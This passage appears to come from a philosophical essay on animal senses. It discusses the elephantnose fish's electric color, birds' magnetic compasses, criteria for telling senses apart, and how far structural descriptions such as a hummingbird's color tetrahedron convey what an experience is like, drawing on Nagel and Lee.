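Objects also differ in whether they change the shape of the pulse. A *resistive* object, such as a metal rod or a stone, changes only the pulse's strength. A *capacitive* object stores charge and lets rapid changes of current through more easily than slow ones, so it changes the shape too. Living cells are capacitive because they have thin insulating membranes with conducting fluid on both sides, so for a fish that eats buried larvae, capacitance is a sign of something alive.

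In von der Emde (1990), *Discrimination of objects through electrolocation in the weakly electric fish, Gnathonemus petersii*, three fish learned to choose between two objects that differed only electrically. Each object was a plastic tube 2.5 centimeters long with carbon contacts, wired to a circuit outside the part of the tank where the fish made its choice. Changing the circuit changed the object's electrical properties without changing its size, shape or smell. The fish could tell capacitive objects from resistive ones even when both impeded the current equally. In that case, von der Emde and Bleckmann explain, both objects changed the strength of the fish's electric pulse by similar amounts, but only the capacitive one distorted it. The fish probably didn't use sight to make these choices. According to *Weakly electric fish use self-generated motion to discriminate object shape*, the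 species has very coarse vision and ignores it when recognizing nearby objects, and experiments in the light and in the dark give the same results.

The fish has two types of receptor cell for this task, A and B. One type responds to the strength of the pulse and the other to both its strength and shape, so the brain has to compare the two to recover the shape. An eye with two types of cone works in the same way, and both systems should fail if one type of cell stops responding. *The sensing of electrical capacitances by weakly electric mormyrid fish* describes a possible example. In water about eight times as conductive as in most of these experiments, the pulses were much weaker and the fish could no longer detect capacitance reliably. The suggested reason is that only the more sensitive B cells were still responding. If so, the fish would have been in a similar position to a color-blind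 animal with only one working type of cone.

The comparison with color has been in the literature since 2000, and *Fish Geometry and Electric Organ Discharge Determine Functional Organization* calls the result a quale, a felt quality. Gottwald, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Electric-Color Sensing in Weakly Electric Fish Suggests Color Perception*, define *electric color* as the change in the pulse's waveform divided by the change in its amplitude. The amplitude is measured from the top of the positive phase to the bottom of the negative one, and the waveform is the size of the positive peak divided by the size of the negative peak. Capacitive objects enlarge the negative peak much more than the positive one.

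| Object | Positive peak | Negative peak | Change in amplitude | Change in waveform | Electric color |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larva, near | 1.02 | 1.10 | +6% | −7.3% | −1.2 |
| Same larva, farther away | 1.01 | 1.05 | +3% | −3.8% | −1.3 |
| Metal rod | 1.06 | 1.06 | +6% | 0 | None |

In this made-up case, amplitude alone would not distinguish the near larva from the rod. Moving the larva halves both changes but leaves their ratio almost the same.

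Gottwald and colleagues measured real pulses beside the chin of an anesthetized fish while holding plants, insect larvae and other fish near it. Objects of the same kind had nearly the same ratio, whatever their size or distance. The measurements fell on five lines: fish that produce no electricity, electric fish, water plants, the larvae of chironomid midges, and all the other insect larvae tested. Chironomids are the elephantnose fish's main food.

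In the feeding tests that followed, five fish searched for items that included tiny electronic components with no smell and no electric activity of their own. The researchers counted how often each fish sucked an item into its mouth.

| Item | Electric color | Share that the fish took |
|---|---|---|
| Chironomid larva | Chironomid | 93–100% |
| Capacitors | Chironomid | 60–75% |
| Resistors with weakly capacitive casings | Other insect larvae | 25–38% |
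| Carbon or plastic particles | None | 0% |

The results are good evidence that the fish use the ratio to choose food, but weaker evidence about which objects feel alike to them. The fish took capacitors with larger and smaller effects about equally often, but they may still have been able to tell them apart, just as a person who eats green and red grapes equally often can. The 1990 training is more useful for Rosenthal's purposes because it required the fish to show every difference they could detect.

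Von der Emde and Ronacher (1994), in *Perception of electric properties of objects in electrolocating weakly electric fish*, used trained fish to build a similarity map, as Backhaus and colleagues had done with bees. The map had two dimensions, and a city-block metric described its distances. In people, that metric tends to fit properties that they judge separately, such as the size and brightness of a shape, while straight-line distance fits properties that blend, such as hue and saturation. The map therefore counts slightly against the idea that the fish fuses two measurements into one color. The fish may fuse them when it hunts but keep them separate when an experimenter rewards it for doing so.

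Gottwald and colleagues suggest that color is a general way of sensing, not confined to vision. This seems right as a claim about computation, because the eye and the fish's skin both use a ratio that stays constant when the strength of the signal varies. The suggestion is harder for a strict structuralist to accept. The fish's space has one dimension for strength and one for electric color, and a color-blind person's has one for brightness and one for chromatic difference. If the two spaces had the same layout, Clark's definitions, which leave out stimuli, would make some electric qualities identical to blue or yellow. To avoid this, he needs a way to assign the two spaces to different senses.

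### A bird's compass and its three possible receptors

Friedrich Merkel and his colleagues first demonstrated magnetic orientation in migratory birds in the 1960s. In the migratory season, a caged robin hops in the direction it would fly, and it changes direction when experimenters change the magnetic field. In 1972 Wolfgang and Roswitha Wiltschko showed that the robin's compass, unlike a hiker's, responds to the slope of the earth's field lines rather than their polarity. In the northern hemisphere, the lines slope down into the ground toward the north, and the bird takes the direction in which they dip as the direction of the pole. If an experimenter swaps magnetic north and south along the same sloping line, the robin keeps its heading, but if the experimenter makes the lines slope up toward the north, it turns around. Researchers call this an *inclination compass*.

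The robin's compass also needs light of suitable wavelengths, such as blue or green. According to *European Robin Cryptochrome-4a Associates with Lipid Bilayers in an Ordered Manner*, the compass is in the birds' eyes, a particular part of their visual system processes its signals, and electromagnetic radiation over a wide range of frequencies disrupts it.

The leading explanation starts from a chemical reaction that Klaus Schulten and colleagues proposed in 1978. A protein called *cryptochrome* holds a molecule that absorbs blue light. When the molecule absorbs light, an electron jumps to it from elsewhere in the protein. This creates a *radical pair*, two places that each have an unpaired electron. The spins of the two electrons can point the same way or opposite ways, and the pair switches between these states. A magnetic field alters the switching, which changes how much of each product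 the reaction yields. The effect depends on the protein's angle to the field. If the proteins lined up within each cell, cells in different parts of the curved retina would respond differently to the same field. On one version of the hypothesis, the bird would then see the field as a pattern of lighter and darker patches over the scene, and the pattern would shift as the bird turned its head.

Birds have several cryptochromes, and Cry4a is the leading candidate for the magnetic sensor. *Coherent Vibrational Wave Packet Motion in ErCry4a Proteins Monitors the Redox State* reports that it is the only bird cryptochrome known to bind the light-absorbing molecule. *Protein and Solvent Reorganization Drives Radical Pair Stability in Avian Cryptochrome 4a* notes that robins produce more of it in the migratory season. In the test tube, the robin's version responds more strongly to a magnetic field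 than the pigeon's or the chicken's, according to *What Computational Simulations Tell Us about Cryptochromes in Magnetoreception*, but those experiments used fields of about 10 millitesla, roughly 200 times as strong as the earth's. *Spectroscopic Characterization of Radical Pair Photochemistry in Nonmigratory Avian Cryptochromes* reports that the chicken's protein responds too, although chickens do not migrate. Nobody has yet found how Cry4a would pass its signal to a nerve cell.

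Another hypothesis relies on *magnetite*, a magnetic iron mineral. Some bacteria contain chains of magnetite crystals that turn them like compass needles, and similar crystals in an animal's cell could pull on its membrane. For years researchers thought that birds had such detectors in the beak. In 2012 Christoph Treiber, David Keays and colleagues found that the iron-rich cells in pigeons' beaks were immune cells, not nerve cells. *Multimodal imaging reveals no evidence for magnetite-based magnetoreceptors in the mole-rat eye* reports that a search of the eyes of mole-rats, which also sense magnetic fields, found no such detectors either. Magnetite detectors could still exist elsewhere in the body, but for birds this now has the least anatomical support of the three hypotheses.

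The remaining hypothesis is *electromagnetic induction*. A conducting loop that turns in a magnetic field develops a voltage, and a bird's inner ear contains three fluid-filled loops, the semicircular canals, which sense rotation of the head. The largest voltage around a loop of area A turning f times a second in a field B is

V = 2πfAB

For a loop with a radius of 3 millimeters that turns once a second in a field of 50 microtesla, about as strong as the earth's, the induced voltage V is about 9 billionths of a volt. Only a very sensitive electric receptor could detect that, which is why induction long seemed plausible only for marine animals.

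Experiments on pigeons provide evidence of a magnetic sense. Wu and Dickman put pigeons inside coils that cancelled the earth's field and created new ones, and found neurons in the vestibular brainstem, an area involved in balance, that responded as the field changed. In Discover's *Neurons in a pigeon's brain respond to magnetic fields*, Dickman said he didn't know where the signals came from. In 2025 Nordmann, Balay and colleagues searched the whole brain for cells activated by magnetic stimulation, in *A global screen for magnetically induced neuronal activity in the pigeon brain*. They found activity in vestibular areas and in part of the forebrain, with or without light. Certain hair cells in the semicircular canals of the inner ear also had the molecules needed to detect small voltages. The experiment shows that magnetic fields can activate cells in the pigeon's brain in the dark, but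 not that pigeons use the signal to navigate.

Keays, who led that work, thinks both kinds of compass exist. In LMU's *Pigeons detect magnetic fields through their inner ear* (2025), he contrasts a "dark compass" in the inner ear with a light-dependent one in the visual system, and suggests that magnetic senses evolved separately in different animals. The best evidence for the inner-ear compass comes from pigeons and for the visual one from migratory songbirds, so the two findings do not conflict. They do not settle whether one bird might have both.

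### Criteria that do not use the quality space

In 1962 the philosopher H. P. Grice listed four ways to tell senses apart: by the properties they make us aware of, the special character of the experiences, the physical stimulus, and the organ. He imagined Martians with two pairs of eyes, who perceive the same colors and shapes through both pairs but insist that the two experiences are entirely different. According to Gray (2012), Grice's more controversial suggestion was that a new kind of experience might be enough for a new sense. Grice also saw that an organ is hard to classify without mentioning what stimulates it, so the organ is not a fully independent test.

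The criterion of experience does not help with an animal that cannot describe its experience. By the other three criteria, the elephantnose fish's electric sense is distinct, because it perceives properties such as capacitance, its stimulus is a voltage across the skin, and its receptors are unlike those of any other sense. The same criteria give conflicting results for the robin's magnetic compass. Its stimulus suggests a distinct sense, since human sight does not register magnetic fields. But the compass gives a direction, which sight can also give, and it may be in the eye and stops working without light.

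The philosopher Brian Keeley wanted a classification of the senses that works for every animal, so he left experience out of it. He defines a sense as a route by which information from outside the nervous system gets in, and he sets four conditions. There must be a type of physical energy (physics), an organ connected to the brain that responds to it (neurobiology), an ability to act on differences in it (behavior), and a history in which evolution or development fitted the organ to that energy (dedication). Without the last condition, people might count as having an electric sense because they can feel a battery on the tongue. Taste and touch receptors respond to the current, but they did not evolve to detect it.

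| Keeley's condition | Electric sense of the elephantnose fish | Magnetic sense of a bird |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | Electric fields in water | The earth's magnetic field |
| Neurobiology | Known receptors and brain areas | Receptor unconfirmed |
| Behavior | Trained choices, prey capture | Orientation in cages |
| Dedication | Clear | Likely, but unproven without the receptor |

By this list the fish clearly has an electric sense. Keeley adds that Johannes Müller guessed at such a sense in the 1830s, but researchers had enough evidence for it only in the 1960s. Birds meet two of the conditions, and evidence on the others is still needed. Ross (2007), in *Common sense about qualities and senses*, describes Keeley's view as a way of eliminating the everyday senses, since its list of avenues need not match sight, hearing and the rest. That mismatch matters less for animals, but quality-space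 theorists have another reason for caution, because Keeley's conditions sort receptors and energies rather than qualities. If a robin's compass and its color vision used different molecules but produced the same kind of visible pattern, Keeley could count two senses even though the bird had one set of qualities.

Macpherson surveys these debates in *Individuating the Senses*, and has argued elsewhere that it is a mistake to choose between the criteria. She treats what a sense represents, what its experiences are like, its stimulus and its organ as dimensions of a space that includes every actual or possible sense. A statistical method can then look for a smaller set of dimensions that matter most. Her proposal maps senses much as quality spaces map colors, and has a similar weakness, because distances depend on which features one includes and how heavily each one counts. She could put the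 robin's compass between sight and a purely magnetic sense. She could put the electric sense near touch by its organ, since both use the skin, but far from touch by its stimulus. The dimension of experience would be blank for both animals. Her space could describe the robin accurately under either hypothesis about its receptor, but it would not determine whether the robin's magnetic qualities belong on the same map as its colors, because it has no borders between senses.

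Other philosophers look at what an animal does with a sense. *The Individuation of the Senses* discusses a conception on which each sense is a system of activities for gathering knowledge. The elephantnose fish's electric sense fits this conception well. The fish touches a new object with its chin, backs past it and swims to and fro beside it. Skeels and colleagues report that fish stopped making some of these movements after researchers silenced their electric organs. O'Callaghan (2020), in *Senses as Capacities*, distinguishes senses by the information they extract and the medium they extract it from. For the robin, the information is a compass direction, but the medium could be either the magnetic field or light, with the field affecting how the light becomes a nerve signal.

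### Rosenthal's test and its limits

Rosenthal wants to distinguish the senses using the same measurements he uses to distinguish qualities. No adjustment makes a sound and a light nearly indistinguishable, so they can never be just noticeably different. He concludes that the same holds for any two stimuli of different senses, and that this separates the senses without appeal to experience. Red and green are not just noticeably different either, so the test has to use chains of just noticeable differences. Such a chain connects red to green through orange and yellow, but none connects red to a smell.

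By this test, the elephantnose fish's electric sense is clearly distinct from its sight. No change in a lamp's light brings it within one just noticeable difference of a change in the voltage on the fish's skin. The test could also settle whether the fish has one electric sense or two, since it has other receptors for the slow electric fields that other animals give off. An experimenter could start with a slow field and speed it up step by step until it resembled the fish's own pulse. If the fish detected every stage, and each stage was just noticeably different from the next, the fish would have one electric sense. If there was a gap where the fish detected nothing, it would have two. Keeley, who distinguishes senses by their organs, might reach a different answer.

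Chains of just-noticeable differences can also connect qualities that belong to different senses. A red lamp may be strong enough that a person feels its heat. If its wavelength gradually lengthens, the light dims until it disappears, while the skin still feels warm. The last visible stage is just noticeably different from the first invisible one, so small steps have led from something seen to something only felt. A network that represents both pictures and sentences in one space might contain similar paths. Rosenthal would presumably answer that his just-noticeable differences hold between properties of stimuli, not between whole objects. The lamp has a color and a temperature, and no color is just noticeably different from a temperature.

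That answer keeps sight and touch distinct, but it also divides hearing. No change in a violin's location, however large, comes close to being a change in its pitch. Applied property by property, the test would therefore assign pitch and location to different senses. Rosenthal agrees that they have separate quality spaces, and he argues against Clark that a sound's apparent location is a mental quality in its own right. Clark had pointed out that the same tone can come from different places, so nothing in the tone's quality determines its location. Rosenthal replies that this shows only that location is not part of pitch, loudness or timbre. Both philosophers treat pitch and location as parts of hearing, so something other than just-noticeable differences must unite them in one sense.

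Rosenthal holds that perceivers locate things only by sensing differences in a quality special to one sense, such as the boundary between two colors or the contrast between a sound and silence. He could use this view to form a further principle, that two families of qualities belong to one sense if a perceiver cannot have one without the other. Every sound a person hears has some loudness, for example, and a person cannot hear a location without hearing something there. The principle would join the elephantnose fish's electric color, strength and distance into a single sense, since the fish cannot perceive distance without a change in the pulse. But it would also split touch, because people can feel warmth without pressure. Some scientists would accept that result. Rosenthal would still have to defend the principle separately, as a second criterion.

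A magnetic compass is also a difficult case for the principle. If a bird senses only a direction, it senses something spatial, and by Rosenthal's account differences in some other quality must reveal that direction. In the robin, that quality might be brightness, if the bird sees the field as a pattern. In the pigeon, it might be whatever the inner ear contributes to the sense of turning. If there were no such quality, the bird would have a spatial quality without any other quality to reveal it, which Rosenthal says cannot happen.

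The robin that sees the magnetic field as a pattern would be the clearest case for his test, if anyone could run it. An experimenter would train the bird to respond when the field rotates by a few degrees, then hold the field still and change the lighting to imitate the shift in the pattern. If the robin could not tell the two changes apart, they would be metamers for it, and small steps would connect them to everything else the bird sees. By his test, the compass would then be part of sight even though its stimulus is magnetic, just as a person who presses on a closed eye sees light when none is there. Keeley would more likely count two senses, provided the compass had its own receptor that evolved for the purpose.

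The test has two practical difficulties. First, nobody knows what pattern to imitate, so a robin that distinguished the two stimuli might only have noticed a bad imitation. Second, the magnetic pattern would shift when the bird turned its head, while a pattern projected on a wall would stay in place, so a moving bird could tell them apart. That wouldn't show that the bird had two senses, because people can tell a painted shadow from a real one by walking around it, even though they perceive both by sight.

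Suppose a single bird had both compasses, one in the eye and one in the inner ear. Turning the field might then look like a shift in brightness and also feel like a slight turn of the head. On the chain version of the test, the field would link sight with balance and make them one sense. If the test were applied property by property, it could not assign the field's direction to either sense, since the bird would detect one physical property in two ways. People both see and feel the shape of a coin, and Rosenthal thinks they have a separate quality of shape for each sense and learn early in life to match the two. A bird could likewise have two qualities of magnetic direction. But the experimenter varies only the field, and could not tell from the bird's choices how many such qualities it had. To find out, the experimenter would have to block the eye and the inner ear in turn, and so rely on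 Grice's and Keeley's criterion of the organ.

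## What a structural description tells someone who lacks the quality

Suppose experimenters had drawn a complete map of the qualities of a robin's magnetic sense. A person who studied the map would know how many directions the bird can tell apart and which of them lie close together. Philosophers disagree about how much that person would then know about what it is like for the robin to use the sense. Thomas Nagel's essay about bats, which began the modern debate, does not claim that outsiders can know nothing about such experiences, though many people remember it that way.

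### Nagel's argument

In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), Thomas Nagel tried to show why theories that treat the mind as physical had not yet explained consciousness. He held that an organism has conscious experiences if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism, for the organism itself. This phrase refers to how things are for the subject, not to what the experience resembles. Nagel calls this the *subjective character* of experience, and other philosophers call it *phenomenal character*. He argued that a theory that describes only what mental states do leaves this out, because a robot could fit the same description and feel nothing. He allowed that such a robot might be impossible, but thought that analyzing the concept of experience could not by itself show this.

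Nagel then turned to bats. He assumed that they have experiences, as most people would of any mammal, and chose them over wasps because people are less confident that animals more distant from us have experiences. He thought that bat sonar works unlike any human sense, and that we therefore have no reason to suppose it feels like anything we can imagine. A person who pictures hanging upside down in an attic and catching insects by mouth imagines only what it would be like for a person to behave like a bat. People have to imagine with material from their own experience, and Nagel thought that no additions, subtractions or changes would turn that material into a bat's experience.

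Nagel argued that our inability to imagine an experience doesn't show that it has no definite character. Intelligent bats or Martians might find human experience as hard to conceive as we find theirs, and might conclude that there is nothing precise it is like to be human. We know they would be wrong, because we know what it is like. So there can be facts that a certain kind of creature has no way of grasping. Nagel thought that facts about experience can be understood only by someone who can take up the relevant point of view. A point of view in this sense is a type that different individuals can share. One person can say what another's experience is like because the two are similar, and the less similar they are, the less well this works.

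A Martian without eyes could understand lightning as an electrical discharge, because lightning exists apart from how it looks to people. Physicists came to understand it better by setting its appearance aside. But setting aside the subject's point of view on an experience seems to mean setting aside the thing that needs explaining. Nagel concluded that mental states may be physical, but that nobody yet understands how they could be. He compared this to locking a caterpillar in a sterile safe and finding a butterfly there weeks later. Someone who knew nothing about metamorphosis would have good reason to believe that the caterpillar had become the butterfly, but no idea how.

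### What Nagel thought outsiders could learn

In a footnote, Nagel says that one must take up a bat's point of view even to form a conception of what it is like to be a bat, and that someone who can do this only roughly will have only a rough conception. He says he is not claiming that we cannot know what it is like. He suggests that someone who knew what it was like for a blind person to find objects by tapping a cane might be able to imagine, roughly, the bat's much finer sonar. He also thinks that people can form a schematic idea of the bat's experience, for example by describing its sonar as a way of perceiving what lies ahead in three dimensions and believing that it feels some version of fear and hunger.

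Nagel ends the essay by proposing that philosophers develop an *objective phenomenology*, a way of describing experience that does not depend on empathy or imagination. It would describe at least part of what experiences are like "in a form comprehensible to beings incapable of having those experiences". One could start with humans, by looking for concepts that would explain seeing to someone blind from birth. Nagel expected such concepts to have limits, but to convey much more than current descriptions do. He thought comparisons between senses, such as the remark that red is like the sound of a trumpet, were of little use. He thought structural features of perception might be easier to describe objectively, though something would be left out. Objective concepts might even teach people something about their own experience that they miss because it is so familiar.

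Fifty years later, Nagel defended this part of the essay in a reply to Carolyn Ristau, who had written about Donald Griffin, the zoologist who discovered echolocation in bats. Nagel complains that she gets him badly wrong, because he never denied that people can learn something about a bat's experience. He says that the discoveries by Griffin and others are exactly the kind of result he had in mind when he proposed an objective phenomenology.

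In the preface to a new edition of *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, Nagel (2024) corrects another misreading of the essay, that science can never understand consciousness. He thinks it can, but only if it expands beyond the methods of the physical sciences. The preface also says that the essay pointed out something we "didn't and couldn't know" about the bat, namely what its experience was like for it. That phrase helps explain why readers take him for a complete skeptic. The two statements are consistent if he means that research can describe the general form of the bat's experience, but that we cannot know its specific character.

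It is less clear that the research on bats counts as phenomenology of any kind. A distance threshold of 1 centimeter describes the bat's experience only if that experience changes whenever the distance changes by that much, and discrimination experiments do not test this.

### Describing one quality at a time

Some philosophers think even Nagel's proposal is too hopeful about the qualities themselves. Rosenthal quotes Ned Block, who responded to the question of what conscious qualities are by repeating Louis Armstrong's remark about jazz, that people who have to ask will never know. More recently, Block wrote that the best one can do is use words to point to something readers must experience for themselves. On this view, the word "red" helps only people who can already see red.

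Rosenthal thinks that qualities seem impossible to describe only because people try to describe them one at a time. A person asked to describe a certain yellow without mentioning any other color has almost nothing to say, but if comparisons are allowed, they can say that it is closer to the yellow of a lemon than to that of a canary. Rosenthal sees no reason why an objective account must describe a quality on its own, since many things are best understood through their relations to others. He also remarks that philosophers who think a person learns a new fact on first seeing red say little about what that fact could be.

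Block could accept the comparison with the lemon and the canary. It works because the listener has seen both, so it still relies on words that point to shared experiences. Rosenthal says it is straightforward to describe a quality to someone who has never had it by comparing it with other experiences. This is plausible if the listener has experienced neighboring qualities. But a human listener has never seen most of the colors near a hummingbird's ultraviolet+green, so the comparison would rely on experiences the listener lacks.

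Rosenthal also tries to explain why Block's view attracts people. Galileo held that the physical world must be describable in mathematics. Colors as they appear to us seemed to resist this, so some thinkers moved them from the physical world into the mind. Since they did this because of how colors appear, people naturally think of mental colors only in that way. Rosenthal considers the move a mistake, since we ordinarily believe that a tomato stays red in a closed cupboard, where no one sees it. But someone could reach Block's view without this history, by trying to explain red to a friend who was born blind.

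### Four ways to form a concept of an experience

Rosenthal is, however, convinced by the philosopher Andrew Lee's argument that some facts about what experiences are like are accessible to everyone. Lee first defines Nagel's terms more precisely. A *point of view* is a set of experiential capacities, which determine what experiences a subject could have. Most people have the capacity to see red and smell cinnamon but not to sense the polarity of a magnetic field. A fact is *objective* if a subject could understand it from any possible point of view, and *subjective* if a subject could understand it only from some.

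On Lee's account, understanding a fact means grasping what it would be for the fact to hold, not knowing whether it does. We may never find out whether the number of electrons in the universe is prime, but we can easily understand the claim. Lee ignores differences in intelligence. A dog cannot follow a mathematical proof, but this is not because it lacks some kind of experience, so mathematics remains objective. He also leaves out imaginary beings with no experiences, since they have no point of view.

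Understanding what an experience is like requires a concept of that experience. Lee finds four plausible ways to get one.

| Route | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Introspection | Attends to an experience of their own | Forming a concept of pain while in pain |
| Abstraction | Forms a general concept from particular experiences | Going from one experience of red to the quality that all such experiences share |
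| Extrapolation | Extends a dimension that they already know | Conceiving of a shade of blue they have never seen |
| Recombination | Puts familiar experiences together | Conceiving of seeing red while hearing a trumpet, without having done both at once |

All four depend on experiences the person has had. Even someone who was perfect at them could not form a concept of an experience that differed from their own in some basic way. Lee thinks this is why facts about specific qualities are subjective. His argument also gives a reason for Nagel's claim that no additions or changes to human experience would lead to the bat's.

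### The missing shade and the missing dimension

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume imagined a person who has seen every shade of blue except one. Hume thought that if someone laid out the other shades in order, the person would notice a gap and could imagine the missing shade.

A simplified version of the bird's tetrahedron shows how this differs from a missing dimension. Each color has four relative signals, u, s, m and l, from the ultraviolet, blue, green and red cones. An observer with the bird's blue, green and red cones but no ultraviolet cones sees only colors with u = 0. Suppose this observer has seen two blues, A and C.

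| Color | u | s | m | l |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| C | 0 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Halfway between A and C | 0 | 0.55 | 0.275 | 0.175 |
| As far beyond C as C is from A | 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The last two are missing shades, one inside the range the observer has seen and one outside it. The observer can reach either by continuing a change that is already familiar. In general, averaging or extending known colors gives a color whose ultraviolet signal is

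u = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

where the weights w add up to 1 and may be negative. If every known color has u = 0, the result is 0 whatever the weights are. An equal mixture of ultraviolet and green has u = 0.5, so the observer cannot reach it from any number of familiar colors. Seeing a thousand more shades would not help.

The arithmetic describes cone signals. It applies to imagination only if Lee is right that people can extend the dimensions they know but cannot add new ones. If he is, the limits of what people can conceive do not match the boundaries between species. Olo, the laser-made color, only extends a familiar range of teals, so people who have never seen it can extrapolate to some idea of it. But if cDa29 has a fourth dimension of color, most other people cannot form a concept of her extra colors, although she is human and can talk to them.

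The bat might also be an easier case than the hummingbird. People can hear how far away a wall is, if only coarsely, so a finer sense of distance by echo might extend a dimension they already have. Nagel raised this possibility in his footnote. Whether it holds depends on whether a bat perceives the delay of an echo much as people do, which the experiments have not settled. A person with three types of cone, by contrast, has nothing that varies along the ultraviolet dimension of a hummingbird's color vision.

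### Facts about structure

Lee argues that some facts about an experience escape these limits. A *structural fact*, in his sense, is just the fact that something is an experience with some purely structural property, meaning one that a formal model could capture completely. "The similarities among these experiences form a three-dimensional space" is a structural fact. "Red is more like orange than like green" is only partly structural, because it names particular qualities. The fact that an experience is identical to itself does not qualify, because it does not describe what the experience is like.

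Deleting every color name from the human color solid leaves a structure that still describes human color experience, though it omits the colors themselves. Someone who learned that an octopus's color experiences had the same structure would learn something substantial about the octopus.

To understand a structural fact, a person needs the concept of experience and some structural concepts, such as number, part or distance. Lee argues that both are available from every point of view. People use structural concepts to understand mathematics and physics, which are standard examples of objective knowledge. The concept of experience is the most general concept of its kind, and every subject has some experience from which to form it.

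The second claim seems less secure than the first. A creature whose only sense was smell would have to form its concept of experience from smells alone, and it might end up with something closer to the concept of a smell. Lee could reply that the creature would be failing to think well enough, not lacking experiential capacity. But the two are hard to separate, since he counts abstraction among the routes that depend on experience.

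Lee answers several objections. One is that the structure of experience might be of a special kind that only those who have the experience could understand. He replies that we can sensibly ask whether an experience and a physical thing have the same structure, for example whether time and our experience of time are both continuous. Another objection is that people can form a structural concept only if their own experiences have that structure. But mathematicians have the concept of a space with a trillion dimensions, and no human experience has that many.

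A more serious objection is that structural facts are not really about what experiences are like, since a purely structural property can also belong to a crystal or a set of numbers. Lee replies that a property can help characterize an experience even if other things have it too. People can notice by introspection that orange looks closer to red than to green, and a complete account of what their experience is like would include such relations. He compares this to physics, where much of what scientists know concerns structure, but nobody concludes from this that they know no physical facts.

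Lee accepts that a structural description leaves something out, but points out that a list of qualities would also be incomplete if it omitted how they were arranged. He imagines two kinds of alien experience. The first has the same structure as human color experience, and the second forms a symmetrical space of seven dimensions with no boundary. Someone who learned this would not know the qualities of either, but would know that the first is organized like human color and that the second varies in more ways. The more specific a structural fact is, the more possibilities it rules out. For an animal whose experience we cannot otherwise know, this is a modest gain.

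### What a person can learn about a hummingbird's colors

The experiments on wild hummingbirds support the idea that the birds have colors no person has seen, though they do not prove that the birds compare all four cone signals. If the birds do, and if the tetrahedron accurately maps their colors, a person can use it to work out many things about ultraviolet+green. The table gives the distance from an equal mixture of ultraviolet and green, with relative signals (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0), to some other colors. The colors are idealized, since real lights cannot stimulate one cone type alone.

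| Color | Relative signals (u, s, m, l) | Distance from ultraviolet+green |
|---|---|---|
| Grey | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Ultraviolet | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.50 |
| Green | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0.50 |
| Yellow | 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Purple | 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Blue | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.87 |
| Red | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.87 |

The mixture of ultraviolet and green is as close to yellow as it is to green, and much farther from blue and red. Purple lies directly across the space from the mixture. Their average is (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), so the two lights should cancel to grey, as complementary colors do. For the observer without ultraviolet cones, green cancels purple. For the bird, green and purple together make a white without ultraviolet, which lies 0.20 from grey and should look tinted.

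A person can also work out which differences they are missing. Every color on the line from green to the ultraviolet corner looks the same green to an observer without ultraviolet cones, while the bird sees a series of different colors.

| Question about the hummingbird | Does the map answer it? |
|---|---|
| How many chromatic dimensions does it have? | Yes, three |
| Which colors are neighbors? | Yes, if distances on the map match the bird's own discriminations |
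| Which mixtures with a gap are new to people? | Yes, the four kinds that include ultraviolet |
| Which lights would the bird confuse? | Yes, those with the same four relative signals, apart from differences in brightness |
| Does ultraviolet+green look like a blend of two colors? | No |
| Is the bird's green the same quality as a person's green? | Only with a theory of what makes qualities the same |
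| What does ultraviolet look like to the bird? | No, unless its place is all there is to it |
| Is the bird conscious of any of these colors? | No |

Most of the positive answers use words like "ultraviolet" and "green", which refer to lights and so cannot appear in a purely structural description. In a perfectly regular tetrahedron, one can rearrange the four corners in 24 ways without changing any distance, so a person who knew only the distances could not tell which corner was the ultraviolet one. A real hummingbird's color space is probably lopsided when measured in just-noticeable differences, which might leave only one arrangement that preserves the distances, but nobody has measured enough of the space to know.

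Rosenthal says that if the two halves of a symmetrical space have exactly the same internal relations, the space represents their qualities as identical, and one half is redundant. In the regular tetrahedron, this would make ultraviolet and red a single quality, although the bird can tell them apart. Rosenthal can avoid this result by defining each quality partly by the lights it helps the perceiver tell apart, as he does elsewhere, but Clark cannot, because his finished definitions do not mention lights.

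Clark interprets the negative answers in the table differently. If a quality is nothing more than its place, then a person with a complete and lopsided map knows exactly which quality ultraviolet+green is and lacks only the ability to imagine it or recognize it by sight, just as someone can know every rule of a language's grammar and be unable to speak it. Lee, by contrast, thinks it plausible that the structure of color experience often depends on the qualities, as large-scale physical facts depend on small-scale ones. In that case, the person with the map knows the consequences of the bird's qualities but not the qualities themselves.

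The comparison with grammar is only partly convincing. Someone who studied a language's grammar and later learned to speak it would recognize the grammar. Similarly, if a treatment like the monkeys' gave a person a fourth color signal, they could presumably check the map by seeing which colors looked alike. But it seems they would also be surprised by how ultraviolet+green looked. Clark would have to explain the surprise as the result of exercising a new ability, not of learning a new fact.

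### Whose structure it is

Lee's argument assumes that anyone who uses a structural fact already knows that the structure belongs to experience, because the fact is that certain *experiences* have that structure. Without the word "experience", the description could apply to a physical or abstract object. For example, researchers can compute the tetrahedron from the cone pigments of a dead bird. It also fits the proportions in any mixture of four ingredients, such as flour, water, salt and yeast, even though those proportions are not experiences.

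For the hummingbird, the condition assumes that the bird consciously sees colors and that the structure of its conscious colors matches the structure its choices reveal. Rosenthal gives reasons to doubt that the match is exact. He cites an experiment by Beauny and colleagues in which people saw images so briefly that they could consciously detect them but not identify them. When forced to choose an answer, they identified the images well above chance. He also cites work by Norman and colleagues in which people's visual systems registered the colors of surfaces independently of the colors they consciously saw. Even in people, then, a map made from choices can contain distinctions missing from experience.

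Another worry is that bare structure conveys too little. Kleiner (2024), in *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science*, traces this worry to an objection that the mathematician Max Newman made to Bertrand Russell in 1928. A mathematical relation is just a list of pairs, so any collection of things can be arranged in any structure with the same number of elements. Saying that some relation gives a bird's experiences the structure of a tetrahedron therefore tells us only how many experiences there are. We can point to the relation we mean when describing people's experiences, but not those of an animal that lacks language. The reply is to require more than the existence of some relation, and Kleiner argues that the problem disappears once the structure of experience is properly defined. Rosenthal's method has a safeguard of this kind, because it specifies a relation that an experimenter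 can test, that of being just noticeably different.

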